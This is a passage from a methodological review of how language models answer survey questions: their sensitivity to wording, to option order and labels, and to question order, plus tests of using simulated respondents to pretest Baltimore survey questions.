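A model can react to wording in three ways that have different consequences for a researcher. Suppose that leading wording raises people's support for a policy from 40% to 50%, while misspellings leave it unchanged:

| | Original | Leading wording | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Model with a human-like bias | 40% | 50% | 40% |
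| Unstable model | 40% | 33% | 58% |
| Resistant model | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A human-like bias is a fault if the researcher wants the model's settled judgement, but a simulated respondent needs it to stand in for a person. A model that resists such biases gives a steadier judgement, but it would answer slanted and balanced questions alike, so its answers could not show a designer that a question is slanted. Instability is bad for both purposes because the answers change for reasons unrelated to how people respond.

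A model can be an unstable substitute for people even when its answers don't change randomly from one run to the next, because its reactions to wording changes may not follow the human pattern. The base Llama models' forbid/allow shifts, for example, were consistent and very large, but in the opposite direction from people's.

If a study tests only wording changes that shift people's answers, researchers may mistake instability in the model's answers for a human bias, so the study also needs controls such as misspellings.

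Trivial changes of format still affected models' answers in studies from 2025. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, asked models World Values Survey questions with different instructions and option labels. The answers varied considerably across these versions, whether the researchers read the probability of the option's letter, scored the whole text of the option, or let the model write its answer.

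Shen and colleagues also point out that stability can be worthless. A method that gave every option equal probability on every question would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the model's opinions. They therefore also tested whether answers responded to changes that should matter, such as the country of the person the model was playing.

### Answers that look good

Chat models may show social desirability bias because their training rewards answers that people like. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested for this bias in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, using a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. People generally consider it desirable to score high on extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and low on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and be upset by stress.

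Salecha and colleagues kept the items the same but varied how many the model saw at once, on the theory that a larger batch makes a personality test easier to recognise. When GPT-4 answered 20 items together instead of one at a time, its scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. With batches of 10, the shifts in other models ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 0.98 for Llama 3.

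Further tests supported this explanation. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized more than 90% of the time that the items came from a personality questionnaire. When GPT-4 saw only one item but was told it was taking a personality test, its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five items at once. Paraphrasing the items or shuffling their order made little difference. Reversing every item, so that agreement meant the opposite of the trait, reduced GPT-4's shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, which suggests that a tendency to agree explains only part of the effect.

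The word "human-like" in the title is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. Like the models, people exaggerate their good qualities on such questionnaires, but the study did not test whether people's answers also become more flattering when more items appear on the page, so that effect may be peculiar to models.

Later work on other models supports the idea that models recognise what a questionnaire measures. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave personality and values questionnaires to eight open models, including Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. The models tended to score themselves high on kindly traits and low on traits such as a desire for power. They could usually identify which trait an item was meant to measure, but could hardly do so for realistic requests and replies that people's ratings had linked to the same traits.

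Song and colleagues then reworded 84 items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the trait an item was meant to measure explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewording and 24% after. Grouping the items at random would explain about 9%. On the values questionnaire, the figure fell from 53% to 43%, a change that was not statistically significant.

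Some of this effect may come from a slight change in what the items measured, since a person who keeps talking after everyone else has finished sounds more tiresome than a talkative one. The reported checks on the rewording used software and language models, so it is also unclear how much less consistent people's answers would have become. A comparison of four base models with their instruction-tuned versions gives better evidence of a wording effect. With instruction tuning, the share of variation explained rose from 42% to 61% on the original values items but stayed at about 45% on the reworded ones. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models more responsive to familiar cues in the wording.

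Vignette experiments are a standard way to reduce social desirability bias in studies of people. Researchers write a short description of a hypothetical person or situation, vary several details at random, and ask for a judgement. Respondents can't easily tell which detail the study is about, so they have less reason to guard their answers. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, ran four such experiments in German and English on roughly 500 people each and on eleven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral families.

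In one experiment, respondents imagined that they were landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men on a five-point scale. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points lower. The instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher, and none of the six instruction-tuned models showed a meaningful penalty. In the American hiring experiment, people showed no significant preference between men and women, but the models tended to favour women.

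Weeber and colleagues do not think that the tuned models are free of prejudice. On a separate test, which asked questions that the text did not answer, the same models still tended to choose the stereotyped answer. Their explanation is that a word such as "trans" in a vignette triggers the polite behaviour that models learn in training, so the method that makes people less guarded does not have that effect on a model. They did not test this mechanism directly, and the separate test also referred to social groups, so such words cannot be the whole explanation. The result still shows that a change of format that makes people answer more frankly may not have the same effect on simulated respondents.

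### Yes, no and agreement

The evidence on acquiescence in newer models is less clear. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, argued that the "wouldn't you agree" questions were unsuitable because the meaning of a "yes" is not always clear. He gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question appeared in a neutral form with two options, such as "valid" and "void", and in several yes/no forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

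In English, all five models were less likely to endorse the first option when the question was reworded to ask yes or no about that option. GPT-4o chose it in 63% of the neutral questions but said "yes" to it in only 37% of the yes/no versions, whereas acquiescence would have raised the figure. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

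Braun's published counts do not support the last part of that conclusion. Saying "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means choosing "valid", but Braun compared the number of these answers with how often the model had chosen "void" in the neutral form. Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" forms with each other is more informative. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of them, so the two shares of "yes" should add up to 100%. In English they add up to 98% for GPT-4o and between 120% and 130% for the other four models. Those four said "yes" to both questions more often than "no" to both, which does look like acquiescence.

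The same models can thus appear to favour "no" or "yes" depending on the comparison. The results may not carry over to opinions, because Braun used one prompt for each form and questions about whether a clause is valid have a correct answer. Even so, the contradictory answers make it hard to treat a single "yes" as a model's view.

The most recent and detailed test, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), separates several of these influences. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, on 20 moral dilemmas, 18 of which entered the main analysis. For each dilemma, he used matched questions about whether the model approved of a course of action or opposed it. He also varied the order of the answers and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang cites an earlier finding by Cheung, Maier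 and Lieder that models gave the same answer to "approve" and "oppose" questions far more often than people did.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest bias in the ordinary yes/no test, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. It mostly said "no" both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of the bias and the position of the answer for the rest, although some data for this configuration were missing.

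GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased in the same test, at −0.08. But with neutral labels it leaned strongly towards the affirmative answer, at +0.42, whatever the question proposed. A pull away from the word "yes" had presumably hidden this leaning in the ordinary test. Of the influences Huang measured, the leaning towards the affirmative answer is closest to acquiescence, though he deliberately gives it a neutral name.

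Tjuatja and colleagues found that letting the older models they tested explain their reasoning changed little. In the newer models Huang tested, reasoning helped in some cases. It brought Sonnet 4.5's bias about 0.70 closer to zero and reduced Luna's pull toward affirmative answers from 0.42 to 0.22. But in Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position and left the effect of the word in place. GPT-5.4-mini's overall bias rose from 0.01 to 0.19 before falling to 0.11 at the highest setting. All 23 configurations showed at least one bias that differed from zero. Because each configuration had so many estimates, a few of the small biases could be due to chance, but the largest could not.

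The main result of 2023 has partly held. Newer models' answers still change with wording that should not matter, often in different ways from people's. But Huang found that the wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided, a pattern the earlier study had looked for and mostly failed to find. Huang measured each model's stance separately, by having it rate the courses of action on numerical scales.

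Huang describes it with the formula

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*))

where *p* is the probability of endorsing an action, *θ* is the model's stance from −1 to 1, *m* is its susceptibility to the wording, and *s* is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. The sign before *m* depends on the version of the question. Suppose that *m* and *s* are both 0.1. If the model is exactly undecided (*θ* = 0), one version gives 73% and the other 27%. If it strongly favours the action (*θ* = 0.8), both versions give more than 99.9%. The susceptibility is the same in both cases, but an experiment on the second question would find no effect.

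A model can therefore appear resistant merely because it strongly favours one answer to each test question. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still hardly reacted to the answer word, which is good evidence that it resists that influence. It too leaned towards the affirmative answer, however, when the labels were neutral. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small overall bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and Huang's estimates suggest that a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first option offset each other. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning answered so decisively that the test could not establish how susceptible it was.

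Huang's models answered as themselves, without personas, but the same masking could affect simulated respondents, whose answers are often nearly unanimous.

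## Experiments that reorder answer options and questions

Reordering the options or questions in a survey can change people's answers even though the wording stays the same, as it did when the General Social Survey reversed its card of 13 qualities. Order can also affect a language model in a way that has no counterpart on a printed card, because the prompt usually gives each option a letter or number as well as a position.

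### Position and label

Prompts usually label the first option A, the second B, and so on. A model that tends to choose the first option may be showing an option-position effect, a label effect or both. Reversing the options cannot separate these effects if the letters stay in alphabetical order, because the option that moves to the top also becomes A.

To separate the two effects, a researcher has to swap the options and the letters independently. A question with two options then has four layouts. Suppose that a model answers a question about whether a town should build a library, with these invented results:

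| Layout | Place of "build" | Letter of "build" | Answers for "build" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Build, B. Don't build | First | A | 70% |
| A. Don't build, B. Build | Second | B | 30% |
| B. Build, A. Don't build | First | B | 40% |
| B. Don't build, A. Build | Second | A | 60% |

"Build" averages 55% in first place and 45% in second, so the position effect is 10 percentage points. It averages 65% with the letter A and 35% with B, so the label effect is 30 points. An ordinary reversal compares only the first two rows, so it would show a 40-point effect of "order" without revealing that the letter caused most of it.

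Researchers often deal with order effects by showing the options in every order and averaging the answers. With ordinary lettering, this model picks the first option 70% of the time regardless of its content, so average support for the library is (70% + 30%)/2 = 50%. That figure reflects no preference about the library, and it would be the same if the question were about a prison, but it could be mistaken for a balanced view or an evenly divided town. A real preference would still show up in the average. If the model chose "build" 90% of the time when it was listed first and 50% when it was listed second, average support would be 70%.

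An average of 50% on a single question can therefore mean either that opinion is evenly divided or that the model's answers reflect no opinion. Answers to many questions can distinguish the two, since people are not evenly divided about everything.

### What remained of the answers to census questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's annual survey. The questions covered facts such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

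People's answers are spread much more evenly on some of these questions than on others. The population divides almost evenly by sex, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The models' answers were about as spread out on one question as on the other. The researchers measured the spread with normalised entropy, the same 0-to-1 scale that Tjuatja and colleagues used for uncertainty. The spread depended far more on the model than on the question, and was generally greater for larger models.

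The main reason was a preference for the letter A. The researchers defined this "A-bias" as

A-bias = P(the model chooses A) − 1/*k*

where *k* is the number of options and the probability is an average over different orders of the options. An unbiased model scores 0. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was especially strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Training models to follow instructions did not remove it.

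This bias can make a larger model appear to have more varied opinions. On a two-option question, a model that chooses A 95% of the time has a normalised entropy of 0.29, and one that chooses A 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.88. The second model's higher entropy may only reflect a weaker bias towards A. The bias can also determine which population a model seems to represent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly female or mostly male population, depending on which answer came first.

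A further experiment, on models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and Llama families, independently randomised the order of the answer options and the letters labelling them. Both had a statistically significant effect on the answers to most questions. Label effects were more common than position effects and declined less with model size, remaining very common in the larger models.

The researchers suspected that models favour "A" because many English sentences begin with that word. They replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins even more sentences, and the small models then favoured "I". Next they used letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N. Label effects became somewhat less common, but without a familiar letter to favour, the models relied considerably more on an option's position in the list.

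To remove both influences, the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options. For most models they used every possible order, which means 720 orders for a question with six options. After this adjustment, the base models' answers were almost evenly divided among the options on practically every question, whatever the model's size, because the models had mostly been choosing a letter, like the model in the library example.

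The instruction-tuned models' answers still differed somewhat between questions. They were generally spread more evenly across the options than people's answers, and the extra variation did not consistently bring them closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

That count depends partly on the measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving substantial probability to an answer few people choose. Suppose that 4% of people say "yes" and a model gives "yes" 25%. The model is 21 percentage points from the people and 25 from an even split, yet its divergence from the people is about twice its divergence from an even split. The overall conclusion also holds under the measure from Santurkar's study of Pew questions, with which the researchers again found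 every model they tested closer to an even split than to any demographic group.

The models also had no persona, so an even split between male and female is a sensible result. An even split on whether someone gave birth in the past year is much harder to defend, because a model that used ordinary knowledge would mostly answer "no".

This tendency towards even answers suggests another explanation for earlier findings about whose opinions models reflect. Suppose a model always answers 50/50, while one group of people divides 55/45 on a question and another divides 80/20. The model will seem to represent the first group, even if it learned nothing from that group's writing. Santurkar's study found that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups answered the same surveys more evenly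 than other income, political and religious groups did. People aged 65 or over and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, had the least even answers.

### Reversed scales in newer models

Later models do not all favour the first option. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, tested nine instruction-tuned models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They made eleven changes to each question, such as reversing the options, removing "don't know", adding typing errors and paraphrasing the text. Each model answered the original and every changed version 25 times, giving 167,400 simulated interviews.

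All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. This recency effect ranged from weak to strong across models. Rupprecht and colleagues had expected primacy, the usual pattern when people read a list. According to Kang, a 2026 version of the study extends the test to 18 models and 334,800 interviews and still finds recency in almost all the models.

However, the experiment did not separate an option's position from its number. When the researchers reversed a scale, they left the numbers in place, so "1: Very important" to "5: Not important" became "1: Not important" to "5: Very important". The last option on such a scale always had the highest number, so a preference for high numbers would produce the same result as recency. Only varying numbers and positions independently could rule this out.

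This may also explain some of the disagreement with the census study, where models favoured A. The two studies used different labels and kinds of question, and one measured the probabilities of letters while the other collected written answers. Huang's more recent test, which did separate position from the answer words, suggested that Gemini 3 Flash leans towards the first option. There seems to be no general rule about which end of a list language models favour, so a correction based on one model could make another's results worse.

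Rupprecht and colleagues also counted how often a changed question produced exactly the same response distribution as the original. For Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the distributions often matched on more than half of the questions, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged less than 5%. Reversing the scale and paraphrasing the question were among the most disruptive changes, and combining them was the most disruptive for every model but one. For most models, the distributions also matched less often on long scales than on short ones.

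An exact match is a misleading test of robustness, because a model whose answers vary will seldom pass it. A model with a stable 60/40 preference between two options would produce exactly the same split in two sets of 25 answers to an identical question only about 12% of the time, while a model that always gives the same answer would pass every time. The smaller models in the study were less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, so some of their apparent sensitivity to changes must be ordinary sampling variation. A second set of 25 answers to each unchanged question would provide a fairer baseline. The comparison between first and last place is less affected, because random variation should not consistently favour one end of the list.

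### The QQ equality

The order of questions can change people's answers even when the answer options stay the same. In the 1997 Gallup poll, Clinton and Gore each got a different rating depending on which man came first. A simulated sample could fail to reproduce such an effect in many ways, so it helps to test more than whether the ratings changed.

One candidate is the QQ equality, where "QQ" stands for "quantum question". Take two yes/no questions, A and B. Some respondents say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and the researcher calculates their share in each half of a split-ballot experiment:

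*q* = P(the answers differ when A comes first) − P(the answers differ when B comes first)

The equality holds if *q* = 0. Kang reports that the two probabilities were nearly equal in the Clinton and Gore poll, at 0.221 and 0.225, although the individual ratings moved by 7 and 8 percentage points.

An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 45% | 53% |
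| Yes to A only | 5% | 5% |
| Yes to B only | 15% | 15% |
| No to both | 35% | 27% |
| Total yes to A | 50% | 58% |
| Total yes to B | 60% | 68% |

Both totals are 8 points higher when B comes first, so question order clearly has an effect. But the only change is that more respondents answer yes to both questions and fewer answer no to both. In each half, 20% of respondents give different answers to the two questions, so *q* is 0.

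The rules of probability don't require this equality, because different people answer in each order. The prediction comes from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement to describe judgements, with each answer changing the respondent's state before the next question. Kang reports that Zheng Wang and colleagues found the equality held closely across 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. Researchers can therefore look for this human pattern in language models.

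Passing the test would not show that a model thinks as people do, however. Kang proves that a very simple process also satisfies the equality. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If *u* and *v* are the chances of "yes" to A and B when each comes first, the chance that the answers differ is

(1 − *r*)[*u*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *u*)*v*]

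in either order, because exchanging *u* and *v* leaves the formula unchanged. If *u* = 0.5, *v* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.2, the answers differ 40% of the time in both orders. The order still matters, since "yes" to A rises from 50% to 54% when A comes second, and "yes" to B falls from 70% to 66%. Wang and colleagues rejected a repetition model for people because it predicts larger order effects when the two questions have more different ratings, and their data showed practically no such relationship. A language model might nevertheless satisfy the equality by repeating itself.

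A preference for repeating "yes" would break the equality. If respondents repeat a "yes" with probability *r*₁ and a "no" with probability *r*₀, then

*q* = (*r*₀ − *r*₁)(*u* − *v*)

With *r*₁ = 0.3, *r*₀ = 0.1 and the same ratings as before, *q* is 0.04. A pattern of such violations across many questions could in principle indicate something like acquiescence.

### Kang's pilot

Kang tried the test on one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The test used 18 pairs of questions, of which ten came from past surveys, five were new, and three were old pairs with new names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of Clinton and Gore. The new names were a check on whether the model was repeating results it had memorised. For each pair, the procedure was:

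1. Ask the first question and read the probability of each answer.
2. Add one possible answer to the conversation as if the model had given it, then ask the second question and read the probabilities again. Do the same for the other possible answer.
3. Multiply the probabilities to find the chance of each pair of answers. For example, the chance of "yes, then no" is the chance of "yes" to the first question times the chance of "no" after a "yes".
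4. Repeat the test with the questions in the other order and, where the answers had letters, with the letters swapped.

Supplying each possible first answer in turn shows how the model would answer the second question, even after a first answer it almost never gives. Asking the questions separately and multiplying the answer probabilities would miss any influence of the first answer on the second.

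Kang counted a pair as satisfying the equality if *q* was within 0.02 of zero. When the model answered directly, 5 pairs satisfied it and 13 violated it. The underlying answers do not support interpreting these totals as a consistent difference between the model and people.

Seventeen of the 18 pairs were near-deterministic, meaning that one answer had a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the points where Kang measured it. In each order, a fully deterministic model's two answers either always differ or never differ, so with fixed labels *q* can only be −1, 0 or 1. The equality then holds only if the answers happen to differ in both orders or in neither. Repetition, a strong opinion or a preference for one letter could each produce the same result, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

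One pair of questions satisfied the equality even though order had a large effect. With one question first, the model answered "no" to both every time. With the other first, it answered "yes" to both 39% of the time and "no" to both 61%. In each order, its answers to the two questions always matched, so *q* was 0.

Even the 39% is misleading, because it is an average of about 68% with one assignment of letters and 9% with the other. The letters had a particularly large effect on the Clinton and Gore pair, where *q* was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, for an average of +0.18. On 4 of the 13 pairs with lettered answers, swapping the letters changed the conclusion about whether the equality held. The order effect was also larger than the human one. In the averaged results, the two men's ratings moved by 28 and 46 percentage points, compared with 7 and 8 in the Gallup poll.

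### When the answers have almost no spread

Kang repeated eight of the pairs with a prompt that told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the original survey. Seven pairs were still near-deterministic, but the individual answers changed considerably. For one pair, *q* went from −0.01 to −1.00, the most extreme value possible.

That prompt's wording may have contributed to the result, because a model asked to answer as an average person could reasonably give the majority answer every time. A sample of personas with different ages and parties would better test whether the model can reproduce the poll.

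Personas can also reduce the spread of answers. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, collected 500 answers from Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini to each of 193 World Values Survey questions. They repeated this with ten short persona prompts, such as one for a German and one for a conservative. For every group, the answers varied less with a persona than without one and collapsed to a single answer more often. The researchers sampled the answers at a fairly high temperature, so the lack of variety did not come from reading the probabilities of option letters.

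Versions of the same model trained on Reddit posts from each group gave more varied answers, often more varied than the real ones. But neither these versions nor the persona prompts closely matched the way people's answers to different questions rise and fall together across the ten groups. Williams and colleagues compared this pattern in people and in models, and found a correlation of 0.09 for the Reddit-trained versions and 0.16 for the persona prompts, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. The Reddit-trained versions did come closer than the persona prompts to people's overall percentages.

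A researcher can also accidentally remove the variation in a model's answers through the choice of decoding method. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický) compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely continuation, with random sampling on World Values Survey questions in three languages. The decoding method significantly affected how similar the models' values appeared to people's, as did asking the models to reason before answering. If a model gives two options probabilities of 54% and 46%, greedy decoding reports the 54% option every time. Reordering the options could move the probabilities to 80% and 20% without changing the reported answer, while a shift to 49% and 51% would look like a complete reversal.

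Kang lists several possible reasons for the near-deterministic answers in the pilot, including training that encourages committed answers, a preference for particular letters, and strong preferences about the questions themselves. The pilot could not distinguish between them. The two permitted answers had almost all of the probability, which largely rules out the possibility that the method exaggerated a small preference by ignoring other replies.

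Averaging can hide near-deterministic answers as well as order effects. A model that always chooses A picks a given option 100% of the time with the first assignment of letters and 0% with the second, for an average of 50%. In the averaged results, it would look the same as an undecided model or the model in the library example. Combining personas carries a similar risk. If half have a *q* of +0.5 and half have a *q* of −0.5, the combined sample will satisfy the QQ equality although no persona does. Researchers therefore need to report the results for each order, label and persona as well as the average.

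### Longer questionnaires

Few studies have examined question order in other language models. Kang cites a 2025 study by Jivnesh Sandhan and colleagues that gave models personality tests within a continuing conversation and found that sensitivity to question order varied between models. Salecha and colleagues found that shuffling personality items made little difference, even though showing more of them at once made the answers more flattering. A model can therefore react to other questions without reacting much to their order. Kang searched for studies up to July 2026 and found no earlier test of the QQ equality on language models in this kind of conversation.

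Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models complete the whole census questionnaire, rather than just pairs of questions. The models answered the 25 questions in order, and each prompt included a summary of their earlier answers. The researchers generated 100,000 completed questionnaires from each model except GPT-4, from which they generated 500. They then trained a program to tell these questionnaires from real ones. It was right more than 90% of the time for every model, even when the researchers randomised the order of the answer options.

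The program also distinguished simulated questionnaires from real ones at least 99% of the time on questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies, the survey that GPT-3 had simulated well in Argyle's study. GPT-3 had worked from a real person's other answers, however, whereas these models had only their own, so an implausible early answer could influence every later one. But the program might also have relied on incorrect percentages for single questions, and the researchers did not reorder the questionnaire, so the result does not measure a question-order effect.

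Many simulations ask each question in a new conversation, as Suchecki and Florès did and as Williams and colleagues did with Phi-3 Mini. This prevents one simulated answer from influencing another, but it also prevents the sample from reproducing an order effect that exists in people. If such a sample answered the Gallup questions, Clinton's rating would be the same in both halves of the poll, apart from sampling error. The simulation might match his real rating when he came first, but it would then miss the 7-point increase when he came second.

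## Using simulated respondents to try out draft questions

Researchers can test a draft questionnaire on simulated respondents before paying to survey real ones. They might do this to find leading questions or ones that people would misunderstand, or to choose the most informative questions from a list that is too long for the survey.

A simulation could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. "Does your home have running water?" is easy to understand, but in a rich country nearly everyone says yes, so the answers hardly distinguish respondents. "How often do you exercise?" may get a wide spread of answers partly because some people count walking to the shops and others count only sport. A researcher who looked only at the spread would rightly drop the water question, but would keep the exercise question without noticing that it was ambiguous.

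Simulated cognitive interviews were attempts to find faulty questions, as was the simulated pilot after which GPT-4o made its trust statements less clear. Other simulated pilots mainly test whether the answers are realistic. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) used seven methods to predict 16 answers from each of 189 real respondents to a survey on disaster preparedness. It lists refining ambiguous wording as one purpose of a pilot, but its scores measure how close the predictions came to the real answers. A method that correctly predicted the answers to an ambiguous question would score well even if it didn't reveal the ambiguity.

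### Ranking 22 questions in Baltimore

The most careful test of using simulated respondents to choose between questions comes from Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They used the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of adults in the city of Baltimore and neighboring Baltimore County. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, using a prompt that contained the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, then answered the questions that were new in the 2026 survey, all in one prompt.

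The researchers preregistered their predictions and planned tests on July 8, 2026, before the survey began. The survey collected answers from 1,161 residents. The main test covered 22 questions on subjects such as local businesses, transport and plans to move.

For each question, they predicted the average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the answers, and the differences between groups of residents. A predicted average near 0 or 1 suggests that nearly everyone will give the same answer. On satisfaction with local businesses, for example, the simulated residents averaged 0.55, and those in the city were 0.65 standard deviations less satisfied than those in the county. The real average was also 0.55, and the real gap was 0.48 standard deviations.

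Bafna and colleagues then ranked the questions by each predicted quantity and compared the order with the real one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| Basis of the ranking | GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned on 2024 answers | Fine-tuned on 2025 answers | One half of the real sample against the other | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
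| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| City against county | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Black against White | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Full-time employed against unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Conservative against liberal | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 passed the registered tests for averages and for three of the four group comparisons. It failed the tests for variance and for the fourth group comparison, ideology. Most of these correlations are imprecise because there were only 22 questions. For example, the 95% interval for averages runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

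Even a perfect prediction would not reach 1, because the real figures contain sampling error. To gauge the effect of this error, the researchers split the 2026 respondents into random halves 1,000 times and checked how well one half's ranking matched the other's. They conclude that GPT-4.1 came close to this level of agreement for both the city–county and the employment comparisons.

For employment, that is too generous. The sample contained only 51 unemployed people, so each half had about 25 and both rankings were noisy. A prediction has no sampling error of its own and can therefore match the real ranking better than one half matches the other. If the halves correlate at *r*, the paper's appendix puts the highest correlation that such a prediction could expect with the full sample at

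√(2*r*/(1 + *r*))

This formula gives the last column of the table. The limit for employment is 0.84, well above GPT-4.1's 0.57. For ideology, agreement between the halves was only 0.35, mainly because conservatives and liberals in Baltimore hardly differed on windows, buses and local shops. But a good prediction could still have scored much higher than 0.08.

### Which questions would a designer keep?

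The ranking of averages would have been useful for spotting extreme questions. The predicted average was within 0.10 of the real one for 14 of the 22 questions, and the median error was 0.06, but some errors were very large. In the simulation, 85% of residents said they walked somewhere a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents. When asked where they would prefer to live in three years, 75% of simulated residents chose their current home, compared with 30% of real ones.

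A designer could also have dropped a good question, because the simulated residents reported almost no fear of deportation, with an average of 0.02 and a variance of 0.01. Among real residents, the average was 0.16 and the variance was 0.08, a higher variance than for several of the questions about businesses. On a subject like this, a simulation may leave out the people whose answers make the question worth asking.

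A question is informative if people's answers differ, and the evidence that simulated respondents can predict this is weaker than the headline correlations suggest. GPT-4.1 ranked questions by variance little better than chance. On the 12 questions that shared a five-point scale, the correlation was only 0.03, so a designer comparing such questions would have learned very little. Copying the variance of the most similarly worded question from 2025 gave a better ranking over all 22 questions, with a correlation of 0.43. The model did better, at 0.66, when the researchers measured variance relative to the maximum possible for each question's average, so it captured something about how much people disagree.

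The correlations for group differences also depend on direction. City residents are less satisfied with local businesses than county residents, but more likely to call vacant lots a problem. A model that predicts these directions correctly will place the two questions at opposite ends of the ranking, even if it can't predict which gap is larger. When Bafna and colleagues ignored direction and ranked the questions by the size of the gap, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.48 for city and county, from 0.68 to −0.05 for race, and from 0.57 to 0.07 for employment. A designer who wants the question that best separates two groups needs to know the size of the gap, which the simulation predicted only for city and county, and only moderately.

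Fine-tuning (further training) on the answers of about 100 real respondents helped mainly with variance. The average variance of the simulated answers rose from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the real 0.10. The ranking of variances improved enough to pass the registered test, but that result loses significance if any one of four questions is left out. Fine-tuning did not improve the ranking of averages, and the two fine-tuned models gave conflicting results on ideology.

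The rankings also required a lot of information. Each simulated resident was based on a real person's answers to a long survey of the same area from the year before. A researcher planning a first survey would have no such answers, and personas given only an age and a party affiliation may well do worse.

### What registering the predictions rules out

When a model reproduces the results of a published survey, it may be repeating them from its training data instead of predicting how people would answer. This doubt applies to most comparisons between simulated and real samples. It does not apply in the same way to the Baltimore study, because the researchers registered the predictions before anyone had answered the 2026 survey, so its results could not have been in the training data. Registration also prevented the researchers from trying many prompts and reporting only the one whose predictions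 matched the results.

The model could still have known results from earlier years. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, though the prompts included 2025 answers to only one of them. Excluding those ten questions raised the correlation for averages to 0.80 and for employment to 0.75, but lowered the correlation for race to 0.58, which no longer passed its test. Memory of earlier surveys therefore does not seem to explain the main result.

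Copying did explain one of the largest errors. In the simulation, 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, compared with 37.5% in the 2026 survey. The 2025 survey had included the same question, and every simulated resident repeated the 2025 answer of the real person it was based on. Six questions on transport problems had the same flaw, and the researchers rightly kept them out of the main test. Including them would have raised the correlation for averages to 0.86, even though the predictions were no better.

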